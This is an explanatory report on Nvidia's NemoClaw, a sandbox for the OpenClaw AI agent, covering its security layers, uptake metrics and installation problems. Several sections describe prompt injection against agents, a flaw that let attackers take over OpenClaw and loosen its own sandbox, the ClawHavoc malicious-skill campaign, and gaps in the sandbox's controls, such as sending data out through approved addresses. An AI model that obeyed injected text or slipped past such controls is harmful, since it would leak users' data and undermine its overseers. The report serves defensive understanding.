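# How developers, enterprises and security researchers received Nvidia's NemoClaw after March 2026

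## What NemoClaw is and why Nvidia released it

NemoClaw is open-source software from the chipmaker Nvidia for running an AI agent under restrictions. An agent here means a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to carry out a task. NemoClaw installs the popular agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. Nvidia released it on 16 March 2026 as alpha software, meaning an unfinished early release that is not ready for production use. Nvidia has since added support for other agents, including Hermes and LangChain's Deep Agents Code. The case for the project, though, was based on how much of a user's computer OpenClaw could access and what had already gone wrong with it by March.

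### OpenClaw and the access it needs

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. Two months later, he wrote on the OpenClaw blog that it began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". The name changed several times that winter, once because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to "Clawd". Reports from January and early February 2026 therefore often call it Clawdbot or Moltbot.

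OpenClaw contains no language model. The user connects it to one, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and OpenClaw supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which the model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next. Engineers call this kind of software a harness. OpenClaw runs on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine, and the user reaches it through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. According to the United Nations University (UNU), it also has a background process that wakes at intervals to read files, browse the web, send email and run commands while its owner sleeps.

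The program can need broad access even for a small task. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard describes forwarding some voice memos to his new assistant and asking for transcripts, with no further instructions. The agent found transcription software on the code-hosting site GitHub, installed it, ran it on the memos and saved the text to a document on his desktop. To do this, it needed network access and permission to install programs and write to his disk. Managing a calendar or answering email also requires account passwords. The article quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly on the difficulty: "The value proposition requires punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building."

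The same access makes prompt injection more dangerous. In this attack, someone places text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. An agent with a command line and a mailbox can act on those instructions, where a chatbot would give a bad answer. In the January post, Steinberger called prompt injection "still an industry-wide unsolved problem" and advised users to choose strong models and study the project's security guidance.

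### What had gone wrong by March

Two episodes dominated OpenClaw's security record before Nvidia's launch. One was a programming flaw that let an attacker take over the agent remotely if the user clicked one malicious link. NIST, the US standards agency, published the official record, *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), on 1 February; a CVE is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability. OpenClaw's browser dashboard accepted a server address from a web link, connected to that server without asking the user and sent it the user's access token. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), anyone who received the token could connect to the victim's OpenClaw, change its settings and run commands on the machine. Restricting OpenClaw to connections from its own computer did not prevent the attack, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection. GitLab lists a severity score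 of 8.8 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, where "critical" starts at 9.0. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

The settings an attacker could change through that flaw included OpenClaw's own sandbox options and its rules about tools, so whoever controlled the agent could also loosen its restraints. NemoClaw moves the main restraints into a separate program outside the agent.

The other episode involved "skills", small packages of instructions and code that users add to OpenClaw to extend it. As SC Media explains, agents find them on a marketplace called ClawHub. A malicious skill can reach anything on the machine that the agent can. At the start of February, the security company Koi (2026) reported a campaign it named ClawHavoc. The attackers published skills that looked like cryptocurrency trackers, video tools or updaters, with professional documentation that told users to first install another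 program, which was malware. The Mac version stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

Estimates of the scale differ widely. Besides Koi, counts come from the security firms Bitdefender and Antiy CERT, the academic audit *ClawdPwned*, and Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026).

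| Who counted | Malicious add-ons | Size of marketplace or sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT, 27 January to 1 February | more than 230 | – | – |
| Koi, first audit | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Koi, update of 16 February | 824 | more than 10,700 | about 8% |
| Bitdefender | almost 900 | roughly 4,500 (worked back from the share) | nearly 20% |
| Antiy CERT | at least 1,184 | all add-ons ever listed | – |
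| *ClawdPwned* | 49 | 2,556 | 2% |

Much of the disagreement comes from different denominators. Koi's second figure and Bitdefender's are close in absolute terms, yet one is about 8% and the other nearly 20%, because ClawHub was growing so fast that the percentage depended on the date of the scan. Antiy's total is larger because it includes add-ons that ClawHub had already taken down, so dividing it by the 3,498 add-ons that Antiy found still listed would be misleading. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* gives a second figure, about 17% of the skills its researchers analysed in the first week of February, which fits the pattern of high shares early in the month.

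The low count in *ClawdPwned* is harder to explain this way, since its sample was nearly as large as Koi's first one. One likely reason is that *ClawdPwned* measured skills against the OWASP Top 10, a general list of risks in language-model software, whereas Koi looked for signs of known malware and matched nearly identical tactics across uploads. Timing is another likely reason, and could matter even more. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 finds to the single ClawHavoc campaign, so a sample from before those uploads, or from after their removal, would miss almost all of them. Koi and Bitdefender also both offer tools that scan skills, which gives them a reason to publicise large numbers. The evidence safely supports "several hundred by mid-February", but not any particular percentage.

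ClawHub responded by adding two screening services, VirusTotal and ClawScan. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, still found five malicious skills that had got past the screening between February and May, and OpenClaw removed them.

A sandbox solves only part of this second problem. It contains the damage if the agent itself runs a bad installer, but not if a person follows the instructions and runs the installer on the computer outside the sandbox, as the ClawHavoc documentation told people to do.

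### The launch at GTC

None of this slowed OpenClaw's growth. Nvidia's *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization* reports that the project had 100,000 stars on GitHub in January and more than 250,000 by March. Users star a project to bookmark it. OpenClaw passed React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, to become the most-starred software project on the site. Stars do not measure installations, but they show why a large company would want to be associated with the project.

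NemoClaw, which Nvidia presented on 16 March at GTC, its annual developer conference, runs OpenClaw itself. The first news of Nvidia's plans had wrongly described a competitor. On 11 March, Ars Technica's *Nvidia is reportedly planning its own open source OpenClaw competitor* (2026) relayed a Wired report that Nvidia was pitching a rival platform to Salesforce, Cisco, Google, Adobe and CrowdStrike. After the launch, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026) described a tool to improve OpenClaw's safety and the quality of its output. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called OpenClaw "the operating system for personal AI" in remarks that VentureBeat reported. Nvidia intended NemoClaw for companies at least as much as for hobbyists, and Quartz's *Nvidia wants in on the OpenClaw craze* (2026) summarized the aim as bringing OpenClaw agents to the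 enterprise.

Nvidia's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* describes the package as a "reference stack", a worked combination of existing parts. The company says it sets up an always-on assistant with a single command and gives users more control over what their agents do and how they handle data. The same page describes NemoClaw and OpenShell as an "early preview".

OpenShell is the Nvidia runtime inside NemoClaw that creates the sandbox and enforces its rules. NemoClaw adds what makes OpenShell usable with a particular agent. Nvidia's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* lists a command-line program that the user runs on the host computer, a versioned "blueprint" that contains the sandbox image and its starting rules, and a plugin inside OpenClaw. Praise or criticism of "NemoClaw" may therefore be about either part. Complaints about setup usually concern the packaging NemoClaw adds, and complaints about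 enforcement usually concern OpenShell.

The other parts of the launch concerned inference, which means running a language model to get an answer, either on the user's machine or on a cloud service. Nvidia offered Nemotron, its family of openly released language models, as the default, and promoted new Nemotron models at the same conference. It also promised a "privacy router" for users who wanted a stronger model from another company. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Introduces NemoClaw Stack for OpenClaw AI Agent Platform* describes the router as how an agent on a local machine reaches frontier models in the cloud, but the article is a thin source that reads like a reworked press release.

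According to Nvidia's architecture overview, the user selects a provider and a model during setup, and OpenShell sends requests there without giving the agent the account key. The overview does not describe a filter that inspects each request and keeps sensitive ones on the machine, though the phrase could suggest one. To keep data on the machine, the user has to choose a local option such as Ollama, open-source software that runs language models locally. If the user picks a cloud provider, prompts go to that provider under its own data policy.

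Nvidia also had a commercial interest in NemoClaw, which helps explain why it gave the software away. An always-on assistant uses inference all day, and the launch material named Nvidia machines that could run it, from GeForce gaming PCs to the DGX Spark and DGX Station desktop systems. If OpenClaw were safer, companies would have one less reason to ban it and might buy Nvidia hardware to run it.

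### The five protection layers

Nvidia's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, in its October 2026 edition, divides the restrictions into five layers.

| Layer | What it blocks | Adjustable while the sandbox runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Connections to addresses outside the approved list | Yes |
| Filesystem | Changes to system programs and settings; access outside permitted folders | No; the user must create the sandbox again |
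| Process | Attempts to gain higher privileges, runaway programs, dangerous system calls | No; the user must create the sandbox again |
| Gateway authentication | Unknown devices and programs that try to connect to the agent's controls | No; fixed during the build or initial setup |
| Inference | Access to account keys and to models that the user has not selected | Yes |

The count of five depends partly on what is included. Nvidia's *Security Best Practices* for version 0.0.35 and the late-November edition of the architecture overview both list four, leaving out gateway authentication.

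**Network.** The sandbox starts with a network policy that lists the outside addresses it may contact and the programs allowed to contact them. OpenShell blocks all other connections. The user chooses how strict the policy is during setup. The default "Balanced" tier also allows access to several software libraries so the agent can download packages, which Nvidia warns may contain malicious code. The "Restricted" tier leaves those libraries out. The "Personal" tier lets any program in the sandbox contact almost any machine over the two standard web ports, with no check on the site's name or on what the program sends. This removes most of the network protection but doesn't affect the other four layers.

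**Filesystem.** The agent can write in its own home folder and in a folder for temporary files. It cannot alter the folders that hold system programs, shared libraries or network settings, so it cannot replace a standard tool with a doctored copy. Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, enforces these rules. It needs kernel version 5.13 or later, and Nvidia's *Review Sandbox Hardening* states that on a kernel without it the sandbox still starts, gives no warning and falls back to ordinary file permissions. OpenClaw's own configuration folder is also writable by default. Nvidia's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, from August, notes that an agent could use this access to redirect its model requests to an attacker's server, and recommends locking the folder for assistants that handle sensitive work. The network policy still applies to any such request.

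NemoClaw's process controls restrict what the agent can run. They cap the sandbox user at 512 processes, which stops a "fork bomb", a program that copies itself until the computer freezes. The sandbox image leaves out compilers and a common network-probing tool, because an agent seldom needs them and an intruder might use them. OpenShell removes the Linux privileges that would let a program escape its user account. A command session that a user opens into the sandbox from outside does not inherit the 512-process cap, so Nvidia suggests also setting it in the container software if users need the cap there too.

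**Gateway authentication.** OpenShell and OpenClaw each have a program called a "gateway". OpenShell's gateway stands between the sandbox and the outside world. OpenClaw's gateway is the long-running process that, according to OpenClaw's documentation, manages the chat connections and the control channel. The authentication layer decides which browsers and programs may connect to these controls, the kind of access that the January flaw exposed. A new device must be paired first. NemoClaw approves a short list of known programs automatically, but this approval never covers administrator rights.

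Nvidia's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls*, a preview of the August documentation, describes a standard setup that turned off device pairing so users could open the dashboard immediately. By October, a newer OpenClaw release ignored that setting, and Nvidia told users to pair every device.

OpenShell handles inference so that the agent never holds the real key to a cloud model account. The agent sends each request with a placeholder, and OpenShell inserts the key before forwarding the request. A hijacked agent can still run up a bill through the approved route, but an attacker can't steal the key from it. The user can switch models with a command while the sandbox is running.

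### One approved request and one blocked request

Suppose the agent needs to look something up in OpenClaw's online manual at docs.openclaw.ai, an address that Nvidia lists as read-only. All traffic leaving the sandbox goes through OpenShell's proxy, an intermediary that can refuse a connection. The proxy checks, in turn:

1. **The destination.** It looks for the host name and port number in the network policy.
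2. **The program.** It asks the Linux kernel which program opened the connection, so a program cannot pass simply by giving a false name. It also takes a digital fingerprint of the program file on first use, and refuses the connection if the file later changes. Destination and program must match the same rule, as Nvidia explains elsewhere; a program with permission for one site gains nothing at another.
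3. **The request.** For this address the proxy also decrypts the web traffic and reads the method and path. A request to fetch a page passes. A request to send data to the same site fails.

The page loads without the user having to approve anything. Some rules, including the one for npm (a large library of JavaScript packages), omit the third check and cover only the destination and program. Once a connection is open under one of these rules, OpenShell does not inspect what passes through it.

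If the agent tries to reach a weather service that nobody has listed, the first check fails and OpenShell blocks the connection. The agent receives an error that looks like a network fault, according to Nvidia's *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator* (2026). NemoClaw's standing instructions tell the agent to report whether the policy or something else caused the failure.

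The user can open OpenShell's monitoring screen in a terminal window. According to Nvidia's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, the blocked attempt appears there as a pending entry showing the host, the port and the program that tried to connect, plus the HTTP method and path when available. Pressing "a" approves the entry and "x" rejects it. Pressing a capital "A" and then confirming approves everything in the queue. If nobody is at the screen, the address stays blocked, so an assistant working overnight may be unable to continue that part of its task until morning.

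According to the October documentation, an approved address survives restarts and disappears only when the user destroys the sandbox and builds a new one. Nvidia's April description was less exact, calling the approval an exception for the current session. After a refusal, the agent can also draft a rule itself through a feature described in Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor*, but a person outside the sandbox still has to accept the rule.

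In both cases OpenShell checks where a request is going, which program sent it and, for some addresses, what type of request it is, but not whether the content should be sent. Nvidia acknowledges this, calling every allowed address "a potential data exfiltration path". For example, a user who enables the ready-made Telegram rules lets the agent write to any chat its bot account can reach, and the rules would not block a message containing a private file.

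## Stars, commits and releases as measures of uptake

NemoClaw had about 22,900 stars on GitHub on 3 November 2026. The number of people who run it is much harder to establish because Nvidia has not published an installation count. The public numbers measure interest in the project and work on it. They also show when developers noticed NemoClaw and how much less interest it attracted than OpenClaw.

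### Stars and forks

Several websites copy GitHub's totals and so preserve older counts. SourcePulse's *NemoClaw by NVIDIA* has a count from 9 May, jc-aiwiki's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) one from 21 May, OpenAlternative's *NemoClaw* one from early October and Star History's *NVIDIA/NemoClaw* (2026) one from November. The table's third column gives the average daily increase since the previous count or, for the first count, since the launch on 16 March.

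| Date (2026) | Stars | New stars a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May | 20,195 | about 370 | SourcePulse |
| 21 May | 20,575 | about 32 | jc-aiwiki |
| Early October | 22,679 | about 15 | OpenAlternative |
| 3 November | about 22,900 | fewer than 10 | Star History |

NemoClaw had nearly nine-tenths of its November total of stars by 9 May, less than eight weeks after the launch. Growth picked up modestly in June, when the project twice appeared on GitHub's daily trending list, ninth on 4 June and twelfth on 24 June. By early October it was gaining only 143 stars in 30 days.

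A user stars a project once and can then run it for months without changing the total, so the slowdown does not show that people gave up on the software. Someone who starred NemoClaw, tried it for ten minutes and deleted it also stays in the count unless they remove the star. The curve shows when people noticed the project, mostly during Nvidia's launch publicity, but it shows little about what they did afterwards. The Linux Foundation also warns, on its dashboard for open-source projects, that star and fork counts can be artificially inflated, and the totals alone cannot rule that out for NemoClaw.

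Star History's November page also lists about 3,200 forks. A fork is a user's own copy of a project on GitHub, which developers usually make to change the code or propose changes. Forking a project takes slightly more commitment than starring it, but forks are still weak evidence of use, because Nvidia's installer fetches NemoClaw without one. Some forks are also abandoned. The owner of one early fork of Nvidia's code archived it on 4 May with 251 commits (saved changes), fewer than the 266 that another fork already contained on 25 March.

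### The comparison with OpenClaw

OpenClaw had 372,800 stars on 19 May, according to Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026), about 18 times NemoClaw's count two days later. The ratio had probably not changed much by November. If OpenClaw kept gaining stars at its mid-May rate of 259 a week, it would have had about 379,000 by then, between 16 and 17 times NemoClaw's total.

OpenClaw's lead in stars is partly due to its age. Its first commit dates from 25 November 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had 196,000 stars by 15 February, 82 days later. NemoClaw had around 21,000 in early June, 82 days after its launch, so OpenClaw was ahead by roughly 9 to 1 at the same age.

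Neither ratio gives the share of OpenClaw users who run it inside NemoClaw, because NemoClaw also runs other agents and OpenClaw users have other ways to isolate their agents. One is NanoClaw, a smaller alternative to OpenClaw that runs in containers, a common form of sandbox. Star History's *nanocoai/nanoclaw* (2026) lists it at 31,100 stars on 1 November, about a third more than NemoClaw, although NanoClaw had a two-month head start. Despite Nvidia's name and a GTC launch, then, NemoClaw was not the most-starred project offering a more contained agent. NanoClaw also has four times as many forks, but this may only reflect the intended way of installing each project.

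OpenClaw's own team has since given a reason not to treat stars as a measure of deployment. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, posted on the project's blog on 29 September, Lin (2026) wrote that "the actual deployment of persistent agents remains limited" almost a year after launch, and that IT departments in most organizations ban such software by default. Lin was introducing a product for those organizations and had an interest in stressing the problem, but the admission is awkward for one of the most popular projects on GitHub, which makes it more credible. The remark concerns organizations, and hobbyists may be running OpenClaw at home in large numbers. But if OpenClaw can have more than 370,000 stars and still see limited deployment in companies, NemoClaw's 23,000 stars cannot show that companies have widely deployed it.

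### Commits, contributors and releases

Commit totals for NemoClaw come from dated copies of GitHub pages, and the dates are not always reliable. A copy of Nvidia's project page dated 30 May lists 1,426 commits, but a fork already had 1,483 on 25 May, and another copy of Nvidia's page, dated 31 May, lists 1,902. The first copy is most likely older than its date, so about 1,900 is the better figure for the end of May, up from at least 266 in late March.

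Nvidia's release notes give a rough guide to activity in the months after that, because they cite pull requests (proposed code changes) by number. GitHub numbers pull requests, issues (bug reports and requests) and discussions in one sequence, so the highest number approximates a project's total of all three so far.

flowClaw (2026), a company that planned to sell NemoClaw hosting, noted that there were no versioned releases the day after the launch. The later rows of the table come from Nvidia's *Release Notes* as of May, the announcement *NemoClaw v0.0.52 is out*, and Nvidia's release notes of August and October.

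| Date (2026) | Latest version | Highest number in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | none | – |
| 17 May | 0.0.39 | – |
| 30 May | 0.0.52 | 4,280 |
| 20 August | at least 0.0.112 | 9,767 |
| 30 October | 0.0.140 | 13,879 |

Nvidia published a new version about every day and a half on average, assuming it skipped no version numbers. Since August, the pace has slowed to one every two and a half days. All version numbers have been in the 0.0 range, which developers conventionally use for software when any part of it may still change.

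The numbered sequence grew by about 9,600 between the end of May and the end of October, or more than 60 entries a day. Over roughly the same period, NemoClaw gained only about 2,300 stars. By November, 186 people had contributed code to it, compared with about 2,300 for OpenClaw in May. So much activity from so few contributors suggests a team working intensively, probably with a good deal of automation. Nvidia mentions in its August notes a tool, PR Review Advisor, that checks submissions and tries to fix them.

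Some of those entries must be bug reports from people who had installed NemoClaw, and such reports are among the few public traces of use. But the sequence also includes the maintainers' own tasks, and neither the contributor count nor the commit count separates Nvidia's employees from outsiders. Commits also include tests, documentation and updates to third-party libraries, so a company could produce thousands of them for a program with hardly any users.

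The release notes are more informative about the state of the software than about its audience. Much of version 0.0.140 concerns recovery from a failed backup, an incomplete uninstall, or an installer that could remove the existing program and then fail to fetch the new one. Frequent fixes of this kind show that Nvidia is maintaining the project seriously, but they also mean that users have to keep up with a product that changes several times a week.

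### Installations, downloads and community members

No public figure closely approximates the number of running agents. No installation count is available, and there appears to be no published total for package downloads or container pulls.

NemoClaw's installation method makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how many people use it. Users run a script from Nvidia's website, and by October that script kept a copy of the source code on their machines. Download figures from npm, the JavaScript package registry, would therefore miss ordinary installations. GitHub shows only maintainers how often a project's code has been cloned. Nvidia can presumably count requests for its script, but that count would mix first installations with upgrades, failed attempts and automated tests. Counts of container downloads would have similar problems, and they would miss the sandbox images that NemoClaw sometimes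 builds on the user's machine.

Discord membership is not a useful measure of NemoClaw's uptake because Nvidia directs NemoClaw users to a channel in its general developer server, whose members include people who came for other Nvidia products.

In the autumn Nvidia began building its own system for measuring use. According to its release notes of 25 October, version 0.0.133 let quality-assurance runs send a record of each completed installation or command to a test server. From version 0.0.136, the installer and many ordinary commands tried to send anonymous records to the same test server by default, unless the user turned the feature off. As of version 0.0.140, at the end of October, Nvidia had not yet switched on delivery to its production system.

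These records could eventually give a partial measure of uptake if Nvidia publishes them, but they would need careful interpretation. A person who installs NemoClaw once and leaves the agent working for months might generate fewer records than someone who rebuilds a broken sandbox ten times in an afternoon. Automated test runs also send records, which Nvidia labels so it can separate them out.

The summary of Nvidia's 1 December announcement lists ten adopters of OpenShell, including IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow, but doesn't give the size of any deployment. A company can also adopt OpenShell without using NemoClaw.

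### The alpha label

Nvidia has described NemoClaw as alpha software since launch but has rewritten the warning several times. The earliest wording, which survives in the fork with 251 commits, was mild. Nvidia called the project "early-stage", told users to expect "rough edges" and said it was working towards production readiness.

By 25 March the notice described an "early preview" whose interfaces and behaviour might change. By 31 March Nvidia had added that the software was "not production-ready" and had toned down its security claims. The earlier text offered a way to run OpenClaw assistants "safely" in "a secure environment". The later text offered to run them "more safely" and with "additional security", a comparison with plain OpenClaw that is much easier to defend.

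The *Overview* in Nvidia's documentation included the instruction "Do not use this software in production environments". The release notes for version 0.0.8 repeated it, with a warning that updates could break existing settings. By 17 May the release notes mentioned only an early preview, but the project's GitHub page still had the "not production-ready" sentence at the end of May.

On 10 June, Nvidia's promotional page, *NemoClaw* (2026), called the software "an enterprise-grade distribution of OpenClaw". But that month the cloud host DigitalOcean, which offered a server with NemoClaw preinstalled, listed it as *NemoClaw (Alpha)* (2026) and recommended it for development and testing. DigitalOcean's description was closer to what Nvidia's engineers were telling users at the time. A company that followed the engineers' advice would have used NemoClaw only in trials, which leave little public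 evidence.

Nvidia still labelled NemoClaw "alpha" on 29 November, though less prominently. That day's version of the project's introductory page, Nvidia's *NemoClaw*, no longer had the warning box or the words "not production-ready". A sentence about support still said that NemoClaw "is an alpha project", so maintainers answer questions and review contributions as best they can, with no guaranteed response time. Nvidia had replaced the warning with a notice that all future development would focus on "Agent Configs", a new and supposedly simpler way to set up and run NemoClaw. Existing users could keep the old method or migrate.

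Dropping the sentence did not amount to declaring the software ready, and the release notes a month earlier still called it an early preview. The maintainers listed more reliable installation and initial setup first among their current priorities.

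## Installing and running NemoClaw: hands-on reports

When Nvidia introduced NemoClaw on its developer forum, it promised an OpenClaw assistant "with a single command". That command, one line in a terminal, downloads a script from Nvidia's website and runs it. How much work remained for users depended on their computer, the model they chose and when they tried it, because Nvidia rewrote much of the process between March and October 2026.

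### What the computer needs first

Nvidia asks for at least four processor cores, 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of free disk space, and recommends twice as much memory and disk space. NemoClaw normally needs Docker, a program for running containers. In May, Nvidia told users on its GitHub project page to install and start Docker before running the script. By October, the script could install Docker itself on Linux, but Mac users still had to start Docker Desktop or Colima, an alternative, first. Some Linux users could use Podman, another container program, instead of Docker.

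These minimums don't include the language model. Nvidia's *Prerequisites* notes under the hardware table that local inference has separate memory requirements, and they are much higher. Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Runs OpenClaw Safely on RTX PCs and DGX Spark* (2026) recommends the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano for graphics cards with 24 GB of memory. It recommends a DGX Spark, which has 128 GB, for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. Someone with an 8 GB laptop can run the sandbox but will in practice need a cloud model, so their prompts will leave the machine.

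### What the command does

Nvidia's launch-week *NemoClaw installer* (2026), in a copy from 19 March, first installed Node.js, the JavaScript software NemoClaw runs on, if the computer lacked it. If it found an Nvidia graphics card, it then installed Ollama and downloaded a Nemotron model. Next, it fetched NemoClaw from GitHub, checked that the new command worked and started the setup wizard.

The script chose Nemotron 3 Super for machines with at least 120 GB of graphics memory and Nemotron 3 Nano for every other machine with an Nvidia card. An old gaming laptop with 6 GB of graphics memory would therefore have started downloading a model that Nvidia recommended a month later for 24 GB cards. The script looked only for Nvidia hardware, so Macs got no local model.

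By October, Nvidia had moved the choice of model into the wizard. According to Nvidia's *NemoClaw Quickstart with OpenClaw*, an ordinary installation now goes as follows:

1. The script shows a notice about third-party software. Once the user accepts it, the script installs Node.js if necessary, then OpenShell and a release of NemoClaw that Nvidia considers reliable, which may not be the newest.
2. The user chooses an agent. OpenClaw is the default.
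3. The wizard checks the machine, starts OpenShell's gateway and asks where inference should run. It has up to nine options, including Nvidia's own cloud service, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini and a local copy of Ollama. The user picks a model and enters an account key if the service needs one.
4. The user names the sandbox and confirms a summary of these choices.
5. The wizard offers web search and chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. The user can skip both.
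6. NemoClaw starts the sandbox from a ready-made image and sets up OpenClaw inside it.
7. The user chooses how strict the network policy should be.

When setup finishes, the user has a running agent, named "my-assistant" by default. They can talk to it through a browser dashboard on their own machine or in a terminal. If setup stops partway, a "resume" command continues from the saved state.

NemoClaw creates a fresh copy of OpenClaw inside the sandbox rather than wrapping the user's existing one. Someone who has run OpenClaw since January could therefore end up with two agents, and the old one would keep its access to their files and accounts until they shut it down. The practitioner's blog mejba.me, however, told people already running OpenClaw on Linux that "the NemoClaw layer drops in cleanly", which could suggest that their existing assistant was now in the sandbox.

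### Where it runs

Nvidia lists the combinations of computer and container software it has tested. The table gives their status in May and what the October instructions added.

| Platform | Status in May | What the user has to do or know |
|---|---|---|
| Linux with Docker | Tested; Nvidia's main test platform | By October the script could install Docker |
| DGX Spark | Tested | By October a short "Express" setup was available |
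| Mac with Apple's own chips | Tested with limitations | Install Apple's command-line developer tools and start Docker Desktop or Colima first |
| Windows | Tested with limitations | Run NemoClaw in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, with Docker Desktop; Express setup by October |
| Nvidia N1x machines | Not listed | A preview in October; outside the supported set until Nvidia finishes tests on physical machines |

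Untested combinations may still work. Nvidia says so itself, and warns that they may have problems. Intel-based Macs are not on the May list.

The dashboard is also slightly more exposed on Windows. Under WSL it listens on all network interfaces, because Windows could not otherwise reach it from outside the Linux environment, while on other systems it accepts connections only from the computer that runs it. The full dashboard address contains an access token, which Nvidia tells users to treat as a password.

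### Problems that users reported

Threads on Nvidia's developer forums show which installation steps failed and on what hardware. Several of the complaints came from owners of the DGX Spark, Nvidia's own showcase machine. The threads can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people seldom post about an installation that worked.

When a Spark first starts, it opens a web page that prominently displays Nvidia's NemoClaw guide. A poster in *OpenClaw w/ Nemotron-3-Super NVFP4 TensorRT inference on Spark Discussion* ran the basic script, which quit after the second or third step. Starting the wizard by hand repeated the third step and left a duplicate Docker image on the disk. The poster then found that the Spark needed another, "hard to spot" command, `setup-spark`, to fix a conflict between Docker and the way the machine's operating system limits resources. According to Nvidia, NemoClaw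 handled the conflict automatically by 28 April, so the complaint probably dates from the first six weeks. Another Spark owner wrote on the forum that Nvidia's instructions had worked without any changes.

In *Nemoclaw won't install NIMs on DGX Spark*, the user blaine.morgan described trying to install a NIM, a model that Nvidia packages in a container, to run inference on the Spark itself. The installation nearly finished, then failed and switched to Nvidia's cloud service. This created a privacy risk, because a user who had asked for local inference and missed the switch could have ended up with a working assistant that sent every prompt to Nvidia. By October the wizard's standard menu no longer listed NIMs by name, and Nvidia's preferred local option on the Spark was vLLM, a different program for serving models.

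*[BUG] RTX 5070 Ti* describes a Windows installation in which the wizard reported that it had created the sandbox, but every later step failed with "sandbox not found". The graphics card worked and OpenShell's diagnostic check had passed. A second user had the same problem on a laptop with an RTX 5090, which makes a fault specific to one computer less likely, though both users had recent Nvidia cards. By October, Nvidia had changed the wizard to check that it could reach the gateway, the dashboard and the model, and to mark the sandbox as not ready if the model did not respond.

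In the most damaging report, *NemoClaw sandbox*, a user with an Apple-chip Mac described losing everything in the sandbox when its container ran out of memory and restarted. Nvidia had documented storage that would survive such restarts, but the user found that setup had never created it. The loss happened on or after 10 April 2026, if the number in the sandbox image's name is read as a Unix timestamp. This fault was worse than a failed installation because it appeared only after the assistant had begun to accumulate files and memories. The October installer backs up every registered sandbox before an upgrade, but that does not help if a container crashes between upgrades.

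Many other faults have known remedies. The ones below come from Nvidia's troubleshooting guide, its project page and a playbook for DGX machines that includes gateway and dashboard faults.

| What the user sees | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Setup fails while loading the sandbox image | Less than 8 GB of memory | Add memory, or set aside at least 8 GB of disk as substitute memory, which is slower |
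| Setup cannot reach Docker | Docker is not running | Start Docker; a diagnostic command confirms the fault but does not repair it |
| "Command not found" after installation | The terminal has not loaded the new program's location | Reload the terminal's settings or open a new window |
| Port 8080 is in use | Another container or an old OpenShell gateway | Run the wizard again; it reuses a healthy gateway and replaces a stale one when it safely can |
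| The internal name-lookup service keeps crashing | A known fault on some hardware | Run the installer again to get the fix |
| The dashboard does not load | The connection from the browser to the sandbox has gone stale | Run NemoClaw's "recover" command |

The memory fault can occur on a small computer even when the user has chosen a cloud model. The sandbox image is about 2.4 GB compressed. To load it, NemoClaw runs Docker, the k3s container manager and the OpenShell gateway at once, while another process holds the unpacked image in memory. When memory runs out, Linux kills a program to free some. The sandbox alone therefore needs the 8 GB minimum.

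A fault appears in such a list because it came up often enough, among users or in Nvidia's own testing, for someone to write down a fix, but the list does not show how many people had the problem. Several of the fixes are to run the installer or the wizard again, which suits a newcomer better than editing configuration files but gives them little idea of what went wrong.

### Adam Conway's trial for XDA

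Adam Conway, lead technical editor of the technology site XDA, ran the most detailed independent trial. He used NemoClaw for several days around the start of April on a Lenovo ThinkStation PGX, according to a summary of his article by Claw Times, a news site that follows OpenClaw. Lenovo's *ThinkStation PGX Spec* (2026) lists 128 GB of memory for the machine, which has the same GB10 chip as the DGX Spark. His hardware was therefore very close to a platform that Nvidia supported and recommended, and it had plenty of memory for a local model.

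Conway liked that NemoClaw blocks unapproved addresses by default, isolates the agent from his other files, and enforces the rules from outside the agent. He concluded that running OpenClaw inside NemoClaw was "much better than running it bare".

Daily use went less well for Conway. OpenClaw's gateway could not read its list of approvals because the folder belonged to the administrator account instead of the sandbox user. He had to change the folder's owner by hand, although the fault was already documented. NemoClaw's Telegram connection required an Nvidia account key even though he was running his model locally through Ollama, and it passed messages through Nvidia's systems in a way he found poorly documented. After a night of running, the dashboard became unreachable, though the agent kept answering in Telegram.

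The default network policy caused Conway the most trouble. It had ready-made rules for only two package registries, PyPI and npm, and it blocked even a weather lookup. He called the assistant "almost useless out of the box".

Nvidia had dealt with some of these complaints by October, according to its instructions from that month. Connecting Telegram required only a bot token from Telegram, and the dashboard had a recovery command. The default policy tier also allowed access to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Homebrew, another source of software. It still blocked weather lookups, but the user could add a ready-made, read-only rule to allow them. Keeping the block while making it easier to lift is defensible for a security product, because a default that let an agent contact anything it might find useful would restrict little.

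Conway's larger objection applies regardless of version. The connections to email, calendars and chat apps that make OpenClaw useful also expose it to prompt injection, and the model still has to decide which text to follow. "OpenShell can't inspect the meaning of a request, only the destination," he wrote. OpenShell also checks the program and the type of request, but those checks would not catch an agent tricked by a malicious email into sending a private document through an approved mail account.

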